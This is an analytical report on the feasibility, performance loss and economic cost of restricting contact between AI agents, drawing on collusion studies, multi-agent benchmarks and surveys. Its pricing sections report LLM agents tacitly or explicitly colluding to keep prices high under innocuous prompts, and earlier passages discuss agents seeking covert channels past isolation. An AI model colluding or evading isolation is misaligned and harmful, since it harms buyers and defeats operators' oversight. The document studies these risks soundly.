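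Operators can narrow the channels that remain between agents, but they can seldom close them. How much a narrow channel matters depends on what the agents need to exchange. At one bit per second, a yes or no takes one second, but a page of 2,000 characters takes more than four hours, which would badly hamper agents trying to share code.

Computers have changed since the 1970s, and an operator can now remove many shared components by putting agents on separate machines. Lampson and Lipner were also concerned with the worst case, a program designed to leak information. Most agents don't look for ways to reach each other, and separate folders and logins will keep those apart at modest cost. Protecting against the few that do look is the expensive part. Whoever writes a restriction can therefore change its cost considerably by specifying which case operators must guard against.

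### Agents with different owners

All these steps depend on one operator having authority over every agent. When agents belong to different owners, each owner can list, cut and test connections only on its own side. Two firms could each have complete internal isolation while one firm's agents interact with the other's through an outside website.

Enforcing a rule on contact between different owners' agents also requires a way to recognise an agent, and no reliable one exists yet. No body issues identities to agents the way a registry issues company numbers. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing foundations that other controls depend on.

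A large supplier could add an identifying label to the agents it hosts. But when someone downloads a model and runs it at home with open-source software, the agent has no such label unless that person adds one. Some agents can also operate ordinary graphical interfaces, so a website may receive the same clicks and completed forms from an agent as from a human customer.

Because agents can pose as people, a retailer under a ban on contact with outside agents would have to ask every customer to prove they are human, or risk breaking the law unknowingly. Most of the nuisance would fall on human customers, who have nothing to do with the problem. A list of approved agents would help the retailer deal with those on the list, but would not expose agents that pose as people.

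A trustworthy label saying "AI agent" would not be enough to enforce some rules. Enforcing a ban on contact outside one owner's systems requires knowing who owns each agent, and enforcing a limit on contact between copies of one model requires knowing which model each agent runs. Owners may want to keep both facts confidential. Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction. They do not directly analyse interactions between agents that both belong to private individuals, where a restriction would be hardest to enforce.

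### Coordination through prices

Even if an operator blocked every message between agents, the agents could still respond to the behaviour they observe in each other. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing, because sellers have to show their prices to customers, and competitors can see them too.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once and had agreed on explicit minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

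Anthropic calls this collusion, but equal prices alone do not prove it. In a market with identical goods and costs, strong competition also drives all sellers to the same price, close to cost. Knowing how far above 10 the matched prices stayed would settle the matter, but Anthropic's account does not include that figure.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) measured this gap by having two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent received both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It could write plans for its next turn, but it could communicate with the other agent only through its price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program.

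The products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper firm wins more customers without winning all of them. In the basic version, with a cost of 1 per unit, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the final 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The following values come from working the formula through.

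| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's sales | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 47 | 22.3 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | 1.92 | 1.92 | 36 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.65 | 1.92 | 63 | 41.2 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. When both charge 1.92, each earns about 50% more. Either firm could then earn about 7 more in a single period by undercutting the other. But if the other firm responds by cutting its price and both end up at 1.47, the undercutter earns about 11 less in every later period. A seller that expects this response has good reason to keep its price high, even without any promise or threat.

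Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. In the first, they repeated that the agent should protect profit, and in the second, they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units. Prices ended above the competitive level under both instructions but were much higher under the first. There, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the maximum the two firms could have earned together. Neither wording looks like an instruction to collude, so a regulator who read the prompts would find nothing to object to.

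Fish and colleagues also tested why prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences in the agents' plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But those 239 were a tiny fraction of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, and what an agent writes may not be what drives its choices. The researchers therefore restarted the experiment from an earlier period, after replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the sentence count because only the agent's plans had changed.

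GPT-4 is an old model, and the main data date from December 2023 and January 2024. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings also hold with GPT-5.2, with random noise in the market, with unequal demand for the two products and when the firms use different kinds of pricing algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* still simulates a market with few sellers, no new entrants and no customers who bargain.

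Agents can also coordinate on things other than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms sold several goods and their agents chose how much to supply. The agents divided the market between themselves.

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the price of fuel and its cost. The programs learned from data and, according to their suppliers, mostly ran without human intervention, though they were not language models.

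Nobody had published a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones had. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes how they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it responded to the weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them with changes in the summer of 2017.

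Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for instance by having more ambitious managers. To reduce this bias, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from adoption across its brand. The method works only if the brand did not at the same time change something else that affects margins.

Clark and Ershov estimate that adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all stations had adopted it than if none had. These percentages are of the margin, not the pump price, so a station that earned 10 cents a litre would earn about 11.5 cents after the average increase, and almost 14 cents in a small market where every station had the software.

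Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Better demand forecasting could also raise margins without harming competition, but it should help stations without local competitors too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Stations in those markets also became more likely after adoption to match a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, the response that makes undercutting unprofitable in the table above. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

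It is unclear whether isolation would have helped. If neighbouring stations bought their software from the same supplier, the supplier's system may have connected them, and a rule could require the supplier to keep their data apart. If they used different suppliers, they were linked only by their posted prices. Clark and Ershov could not observe which program each station used, and they recommend that competition authorities take a census.

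Removing that last link would mean hiding prices from competitors. Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, which gives the programs data to learn from and a clear view of competitors' prices. Hiding prices would also keep drivers from comparing them, so a restriction that prevented this form of coordination would sacrifice some of the competition it was meant to protect.

### Copies of one model

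Agents may also act alike without observing each other. A language model turns its input into probabilities for what comes next, and the program that runs it usually picks at random according to those probabilities. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions and information start with the same probabilities. Only their random picks can differ, and these will usually match if one option is much more likely than the others.

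Anthropic describes agents as "low variance" because they tend to make the same choices. In one case, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of code the same name, so 35% of possible pairs (153 of 435) shared that name. If the agents had picked at random from a hundred equally likely names, about 1% of pairs would have matched. Agents also make similar choices in more open-ended tasks. Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, and several in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it told a swarm of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program.

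Cutting the links between copies of a model does not stop them from acting alike. An operator can give the copies different information or instructions, which takes little effort but may leave some without facts they need. Using models from several developers makes the agents differ more, but the operator then has to test and maintain each model, and some will be worse at the job than the best one available. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

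Such variety would make it less likely that many agents make the same mistake. It may do little to lower prices, since Fish and colleagues found that prices were still above the competitive level when competing firms used different pricing algorithms.

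## How much performance is lost when agents cannot coordinate

Preventing agents from communicating takes engineering time and can also make them perform worse. On some tasks, a group that communicates does much better than any arrangement without communication, but on others a single agent does best, so a ban on communication doesn't reduce performance.

### How to measure the loss

Under a ban on contact, an operator can still use one agent alone, or several separate agents whose results an ordinary program collects. The loss from the ban is the gap between a coordinating group and the better of these two options:

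performance loss = C − max(S, I)

Here C is the best result that coordinating agents achieve, S is the result of one agent alone, and I is the result of several agents working without contact, all using the same amount of compute. A negative difference counts as a loss of zero, because an operator free to choose would not have used a coordinating group for that task.

Suppose agents that coordinate solve 60 of 100 tasks, agents working separately solve 50, and a single agent solves 40. A ban on coordination would therefore lose 10 tasks. Comparing the coordinating agents with the single agent would overstate the loss as 20, because the ban would still allow several agents to work separately.

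Equal cost matters because groups tend to use more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers usually charge for. If a group uses three times as many tokens as a single agent, part of its lead may come from the extra spending, which would still be possible under a ban. This definition does not account for time. Agents working in parallel may finish sooner than one agent doing the same amount of work, which matters more for the speed of AI research than for the quality of a result.

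### Six benchmarks and five arrangements

The broadest comparison so far comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six benchmarks in five arrangements:

- one agent alone
- separate agents whose answers a final step strings together
- agents under an orchestrator that checks their work
- agents that debate as equals
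- a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct messages

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The groups usually had three working agents.

The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks. The losses and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages that Kim and colleagues report.

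| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents | Best coordinating group | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 (orchestrator) | about 8 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | about 56 | 66.4 (debate) | 3.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | about 21 | 34.7 (debate) | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 0 |
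| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 0 |

The sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, consists of command-line tasks. Separate agents solved 35.0% of them, a single agent 34.4% and an orchestrated group 27.8%. The tests on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified used only 20 tasks each, so differences of a few points on either may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues report that groups of agents scored between 80.8% higher and 70.0% lower than a single agent. Neither figure measures the loss from a ban on coordination. The 80.8% gain came from an orchestrated group on the finance questions, where separate agents already beat the single agent by about 57%. Switching from the orchestrated group to separate agents under a ban would lower the score by about 8 points, or 13%. The 70.0% drop came from separate agents on PlanCraft. A ban would still allow separate agents,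 but an operator could avoid the drop by using one agent.

Judging by the records of the agents' work, the two benchmarks probably differ so much because only one has tasks that divide naturally among agents. For a question about a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent can craft a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. An orchestrated group gave the recipe, the inventory check and the crafting to different agents, although all of them could see the inventory. The agents then used much of their budget on messages about the task.

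On PlanCraft, a single agent solved 56.8% of the tasks and an orchestrated group solved 28.2%, so an operator that had chosen the group would gain from a ban on coordination. The definition of loss ignores such gains because it assumes that operators know which arrangement suits a task, though many probably don't.

Part of the measured loss may also reflect unequal token use. Kim and colleagues write that they gave every arrangement the same token budget, but they also report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. Elsewhere they give the same ratios for the number of turns. Their efficiency figures suggest that token use did differ. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as an orchestrated group, but the two solved nearly the same share of tasks on average, so the group must have used about three times as many tokens. If token use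 had been equal, the losses in the table would probably have been smaller.

### Errors and the turning point near 45%

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among separate agents, compared with 4.4 under an orchestrator. They estimated these factors from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work that failures cause, not of how often agents fail. On average, separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the rate of a single agent (53.4%). Agents under an orchestrator failed on 53.7%.

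The final step also joined the separate agents' answers without checking them, comparing them or taking a vote. Even if agents were banned from contacting each other, an ordinary program could still pick the most common answer or run the software's tests on each proposed repair. The experiment therefore probably understates how well separate agents can perform, which is another reason to treat the losses in the table as high estimates.

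Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical formula to the 260 results to predict which arrangement suits a task. In this formula, extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. A plausible explanation is that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, while the overhead of coordinating remains. The 45% rule also held for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

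The turning point is much less certain than a single figure suggests. It is the ratio of two coefficients. One, for the number of agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other captures how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's score, and it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for results on the same benchmark being related (its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105). The table also contains a counterexample, a small gain for debating agents on WorkBench, where one agent already solved 62.9% of tasks.

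The formula explains about 37% of the variation in results held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting their scores. It picked the best one in 87% of the held-back cases, compared with 20% for a random guess.

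All nine models are now old. They were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. The researchers later tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, with these percentages:

| Model | One agent | Separate agents | Best coordinating group | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
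| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 | 12 |

The loss persisted in the three newer models, and for the two Gemini models it was well above the earlier average of 2.9. All three models had the same score on an index of general ability, so the index alone does not predict how much a model gains from coordination. The formula wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for each of them. Later models have overtaken these three, so the study's results do not establish how large the benefit of coordination is today. If the idea behind the turning point is right, better models will still benefit from coordination, but on harder tasks.

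### The argument for a single agent

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little loss on some tasks. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from what each agent gets to see. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context (the question, the documents and all earlier reasoning) and M the messages that one agent passes to another. The first agent writes M from C, so M can contain nothing about Y that C lacks. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

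I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent with the full context can reach any conclusion that another agent could draw from the messages, because it can write the same messages for itself and reason from them in the same way. The lowest error rate achievable with the full context, C, is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable with the messages, M.

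The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Both systems spend the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens that a model uses for intermediate reasoning.
- The single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context.
- The messages come only from that context. If the agents can look up new facts or hold private data, they may know things that the single agent doesn't.

The inequality also compares the best possible use of each source, and a real model may fall short of that with either.

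Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence. They used four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families, with limits of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, while the best kind of group, two debaters with a final judge, answered 38.8% correctly. At 10,000 tokens, the gap between a single agent and the best kind of group was only 0.3 points. Groups were ahead at 100 tokens, where the models barely reasoned.

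One detailed comparison was between a single agent and a system in which a planner splits the question among agents working in sequence. On one question set, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 124 questions were solved only by the single agent and 72 only by the sequential agents. The sequential agents considered about twice as many people, places and other named things, which helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but they also drifted from the question more often.

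To test what happens when the assumption of perfect context use fails, the researchers replaced some of the words in the context with random ones and gave the text to Qwen3. With 30% replaced, the single agent did better, but with 70% replaced, the sequence of agents was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the sequence ahead, so a long context is not enough to justify a group, at least in this test. The group helped when a single line of reasoning could no longer separate good information from bad. The study covers only text questions and leaves out tool use, which is a large part of agents' work.

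Another experiment by Anthropic shows how much information a group can lose. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 cases, while groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36%.

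If one agent may see all the facts, banning coordination does not reduce performance on this test and even prevents mistakes. But if the facts belong to four companies that cannot share their files, a ban leaves four agents that each see mostly misleading evidence, and a vote without discussion would probably pick the wrong option. For agents as capable as Mythos 5, the loss could then be most of the 85 points. Anthropic did not publish a result for a vote without discussion, so this is an inference from how the test works.

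### When a chain of agents wins

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) tries to explain why some studies favour single agents and others favour groups. A single agent has to carry a growing record of its work, and its accuracy may fall as the record grows, which the paper calls the attention tax. A chain of agents avoids this by giving each new agent a short summary, but every summary may leave out something important, which the paper calls the handoff tax.

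Their model describes a job of L steps. Each step adds k tokens to the single agent's context, and each new agent in the chain starts from a summary of s tokens. They measure the loss at a step as the negative logarithm of its chance of success, which is close to the chance of failure when the risk is small. The losses of successive steps can be added up. In the simplest version, the loss rises by λ for every token in the context, and each handoff adds a loss of h.

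If every step has its own agent, the single agent's extra loss at step t is λ(k(t − 1) − s). Adding this up from the second step to the last and subtracting L − 1 handoffs gives the advantage of the chain:

D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

The chain wins when D is positive, which happens when

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

Anchan and Sen give the example of an agent that updates an account balance, one transaction per step. They assume that each transaction adds 400 tokens (k = 400), that a handoff ruins the job about 2% of the time (h = 0.02), and that s = 300 and λ = 0.000005. The formula gives 21.5, so one agent is better for up to 21 transactions and the chain is better for 22 or more. If h rises to 0.05, the chain is better only for 52 or more. If h stays at 0.02 but each transaction adds 2,000 tokens, the chain is better for five or more.

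Changing agents after every step is usually wasteful because each change adds handoff overhead. For long jobs, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), which is between four and five in the example.

In the general model, the outcome depends on how accuracy changes as the context grows:

- If accuracy does not fall, a single agent is always at least as good. This is the case that Tran and Kiela's argument describes.
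- If accuracy falls and then levels off, a chain wins on long enough jobs only if the total attention tax that a new agent avoids is larger than one handoff tax.
- If the loss keeps growing without limit, a chain eventually wins whatever a handoff costs.

The model also covers agents that all attempt the same step and then vote. With enough agents, voting is more accurate than having one agent think for longer at the same cost, if the mistakes shared by most of the agents are rarer than the mistakes one agent would still make however long it thought. A ban on contact between agents would not remove this benefit, because an ordinary program can count the votes.

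Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model, on 100 sets of transactions at each of three lengths. In the chain, each agent handled five transactions, then wrote a note for the next agent. Some transactions cancelled or released earlier ones and referred to them only by number, so the agents had to remember the amounts or find them in the notes. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right.

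| Transactions | One agent | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Having separate agents each do the whole job and then vote would hardly have helped at 50 or 100 transactions, because almost every agent would have been wrong. The loss from preventing coordination is therefore close to the full gap, which is 14 points at 50 transactions and 10 points at 100. Extra token use does not explain the gap at 100 transactions, where both systems generated about the same number of tokens and the single agent had to read ten times as many. At 20 transactions, however, the chain generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent.

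The model predicted that the chain would outperform a single agent on jobs of about 10 transactions or more, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The shortest jobs in the experiment had 20, so it did not test whether a single agent does better on short jobs. The estimate of the handoff tax was also too imprecise to rule out zero, and the researchers settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs had finished. The results support the main idea for one AI model and one task, but they don't establish a general threshold.

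Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent can get the same benefit from fresh contexts as a chain of agents if it clears its context and continues from its own notes. The performance lost to a ban may therefore depend on how the ban defines an agent. Most of the loss in the table disappears if a newly started copy of a model that reads its predecessor's notes counts as the same agent. If it counts as a different agent, the ban forbids passing it the notes. A rule that erased all memory between sessions would cause the same loss, even if it didn't mention other agents.

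The gain can be much larger when somebody designs the division of work well. Anchan and Sen summarise a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which GPT-5 processed investors' transactions buried in long tables of prices. Taking the most common answer from several separate attempts scored 57.0 and cost $478.40. An expert design with separate agents for each investor scored 96.5 and cost $554.82, about 16% more. Without the expert design, the score was nearly 40 points lower, a far larger loss than any in Kim and colleagues' averages. Six systems that organise agents automatically gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at two to five times the cost. With GPT-4o, a much weaker model, even the expert design raised the score only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because the agents could not do their individual parts reliably.

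### Searching for software vulnerabilities

Anthropic compared separate and coordinating agents on a job that many companies would pay for, finding security flaws in software. In the coordinating group, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and they shared a forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. Another agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

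| Arrangement | Tokens | Flaws found | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 6.5 million | 21 | 3.2 |
| Coordinating agents, all code | 27 million | 266 | 9.9 |
| Coordinating agents, core code only | 27 million | about 133 | about 4.9 |

The threefold difference in productivity between the first two rows partly reflects where the agents searched. About half of the 266 flaws that the coordinating agents found lay outside the core directories, the only places where the separate agents were supposed to look. Without those flaws, the coordinating agents found about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic calls comparable to the separate agents' 3.2. The 4.9 figure is somewhat too low, because it counts all 27 million tokens, including those spent searching outside the core directories.

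The coordinating group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64, including 32 in the core code. A ban would therefore lose 11 flaws if everyone searches only the core code, and 43 if the coordinating agents may search anywhere. The larger figure combines the effect of contact with the effect of choosing where to look. To distinguish the two, Anthropic would have had to let the separate agents choose too. Those agents might have done badly, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices and many could have searched the same files. But an ordinary program could have assigned each agent a different part of the whole code base without any contact between them.

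Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, and the separate agents found nine that the group missed. Together, the two methods found 275 flaws. Anthropic uses separate agents to scan open-source software, but it expects coordinated agents to do better in future because the agents in the group built their own tools and began to specialise. The benefit may depend heavily on the model, since a coordinating group running on another model, Opus 4.8, found only 41 flaws.

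### Building software together

Building a large program is harder to divide among agents than searching for flaws, where one agent's miss does not spoil another's search, because a change to one part of a program can break another. To test this, Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. The company tried five models and three ways of organising the group: the agents formed their own teams, followed a list of team roles, or took assignments from an agent acting as chief executive.

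All the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slow for people, had baffling controls and were very hard to learn. How the group was organised made little difference.

The models differed in how their agents worked together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because their agents rarely touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted changes with substantial work on shared files.

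Banning contact would have done little harm here, since the groups produced no game worth playing. Anthropic reports no comparison with a single agent or several separate agents, so it is unclear whether either would have done better. The number of accepted changes measures activity and is weak evidence of the finished game's quality. The way Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview worked suggests that some groups coordinate very little even when they can. For such a group, a rule that let agents combine finished files but not exchange messages might reduce performance much less than a full ban.

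Larger jobs on real software are a poor guide to how much performance is lost without coordination when nobody has tried the same job without it. Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the result came from coordination and how much from the model's ability or the quality of Sumner's instructions. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the port with a single agent and again with several agents working separately, using the same amount of computing each time.

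## The economic cost to firms and markets

A lower benchmark score can't be converted directly into a financial loss. If a ban on contact between agents makes them solve eight fewer finance questions in a hundred, the loss depends on how much the answers were worth and who answers those questions instead. Benchmarks also don't measure the loss from deals that firms would no longer make with each other.

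### From a restriction to a loss

Part of the cost is compliance. A firm pays engineers to separate its agents, lawyers to interpret the rule and staff to keep records for an inspector. The firm produces nothing extra for this money, and the same people could have worked on something customers want.

Restricting coordination also returns work to people or to agents that work alone. The insurer Allianz has launched a system in which seven specialised agents work together to process claims for spoiled food, according to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer receives 10,000 such claims a year, and that each takes 20 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour or costs $1 for the agents to process. If a ban on contact between agents sent every claim back to staff, the insurer would pay about $123,000 more a year. If a single agent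 could do all seven jobs at the same price but passed one claim in ten to staff, the extra cost would be about $13,000. Ignoring the single-agent option would therefore make the estimated cost of the ban about nine times too high.

The trades that never happen are the hardest loss to see. If a restriction keeps a buyer's agent from finding a cheaper supplier, the buyer stays with the old one, and nobody records the missed savings.

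Higher prices should be counted separately from other costs because the extra money goes to sellers. If a ban weakens competition and buyers pay $1 million more for the same goods, buyers lose the full amount, but the economy as a whole loses only the purchases that the higher price discouraged.

### The cost of making a deal

Economists call the cost of arranging a trade a transaction cost. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, lists its main parts as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring whether the other side keeps them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help determine how firms are organised. A firm employs its own cleaners, for instance, if finding and supervising a cleaning company would cost more than it saved. Shahidi and colleagues think that agents could do much of the work of arranging trades at very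 low cost, and that firms would then change what they make themselves and what they buy.

For a single trade, let g be what the two sides gain, a the cost of arranging the trade when their agents can deal with each other, and r the higher cost of arranging it under the restriction.

- If g is smaller than a, nobody would have arranged the trade anyway, and the loss is zero.
- If g lies between a and r, the trade no longer happens, and the loss is g − a.
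- If g is larger than r, the trade still happens but costs more to arrange, and the loss is r − a.

Suppose agents can find a new packaging supplier for $10, and a clerk needs five hours at $50 an hour.

| Gain from the trade | Left over with agents in contact | Left over under the restriction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | no trade | no trade | $0 |
| $200 | $190 | no trade | $190 |
| $2,000 | $1,990 | $1,750 | $240 |

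The loss on one trade is at most r − a, which is $240 here. The total direct loss is therefore at most this difference multiplied by the number of trades that agents would arrange.

The real r is probably well below the cost of a clerk, because even if agents were banned from contacting each other, the buyer's agent could still read suppliers' websites, compare their terms and draft an enquiry for a person to send. If that brings r down to $40, the $200 trade goes ahead and the loss on each of the two larger trades falls to $30.

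The ceiling leaves out the effect on competition. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that agents may search more cheaply than people and know more about the products, and that both can make sellers compete harder. If sellers respond by cutting their list prices, people without agents also benefit. A rule that kept searching expensive would then cost those people money too, though much of it would go to the sellers.

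### What firms would lose today

The loss from a ban now would depend on how many firms use groups of agents and how much they earn from them. Nobody seems to have measured either directly. The nearest figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

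*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at these large organisations said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agents are still uncommon within any single business function. Across all respondents, 12% report scaling them in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

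Only 37% of survey respondents credit AI with any contribution to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and call its effect significant. These answers cover every kind of AI, including chatbots, so presumably fewer respondents could credit agents specifically, and fewer still could credit interaction between agents. The survey defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps, which a single agent can do without interacting with others.

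Respondents to McKinsey's survey most often reported lower costs from AI in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing, but they reported scaling agents least often in manufacturing. McKinsey asked about costs only when a respondent's organisation used AI in that function, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the saving in manufacturing probably comes from other kinds of AI, which a ban on contact between agents would not affect.

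One in five respondents said running costs were already limiting their organisation's use of AI. Groups of agents use more tokens, so these firms might connect few agents even without a rule restricting coordination.

For most firms in the survey, a ban on contact would therefore hardly change this year's profit. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the answers are the respondents' own impressions and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Profit also excludes part of the benefit, since competing firms pass some of their savings on to customers. And some firms would lose much more than the average. At large organisations, 31% of respondents report scaling coding agents, the kind that most often works in groups. The few respondents with large profits from AI were also 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling non-coding agents. Agents may have produced those profits, or profitable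 firms may have more money to spend on agents.

The survey also contains a sign of the change that Shahidi and colleagues expect. Agents make it cheaper both to produce things in-house and to buy them from others, but the data so far cover only in-house production. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it with coding agents. A firm that builds its own software has one fewer supplier to deal with, and so less need for contact with another owner's agents.

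Trade between consumers' agents and shops was rarer still at the start of the year. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in *Agentic AI and consumers* that most AI for consumers had operated as a tool and left the user to act. That finding is already somewhat dated, because Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since released personal agents that buy products, send e-mails and make reservations. Von Thun describes these agents in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*. It is unclear how many people let them spend money.

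### What they might lose later

The larger potential loss is trade that does not exist yet, and forecasts of it come mostly from firms that sell related products or services. McKinsey, which advises retailers on preparing for this trade, predicted in *The agentic commerce opportunity* (2025) that agents could account for up to $1 trillion of American retail revenue by 2030.

Sales figures also overstate what a restriction would cost, because people would buy most of those goods anyway, through a website or in a shop. The loss is the extra cost of arranging the purchases, plus the benefit of any that no longer happen. If agents saved buyers and sellers the equivalent of 2% of the price, which is only a guess, the loss on a trillion dollars of sales a year would be $20 billion. Even that assumes that every purchase requires two agents to communicate, but a buyer's agent that fills in a shop's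 ordinary order form may not deal with another agent.

The academic forecasts are more careful but contain no comparable total. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works at Amazon, which has a large stake in whether outside agents may shop on its site. The chapter states that the views are the researchers' own.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already hire human agents or rely on large matching platforms, such as property, recruitment and freelance work. An agent can request dozens of quotes at once and keep watching for a better offer long after a person would give up. They think the more important effect may be on projects nobody would have attempted before. In the calculation above, these are the trades for which g lies between a and r.

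But they also predict that people will adopt agents more readily where their preferences are simple. Somebody selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about schools, noise, commuting time, layout and many other things, and can't list them all for an agent. The two predictions conflict for house buyers, who have good reason to hire help but would find it very hard to explain what they want.

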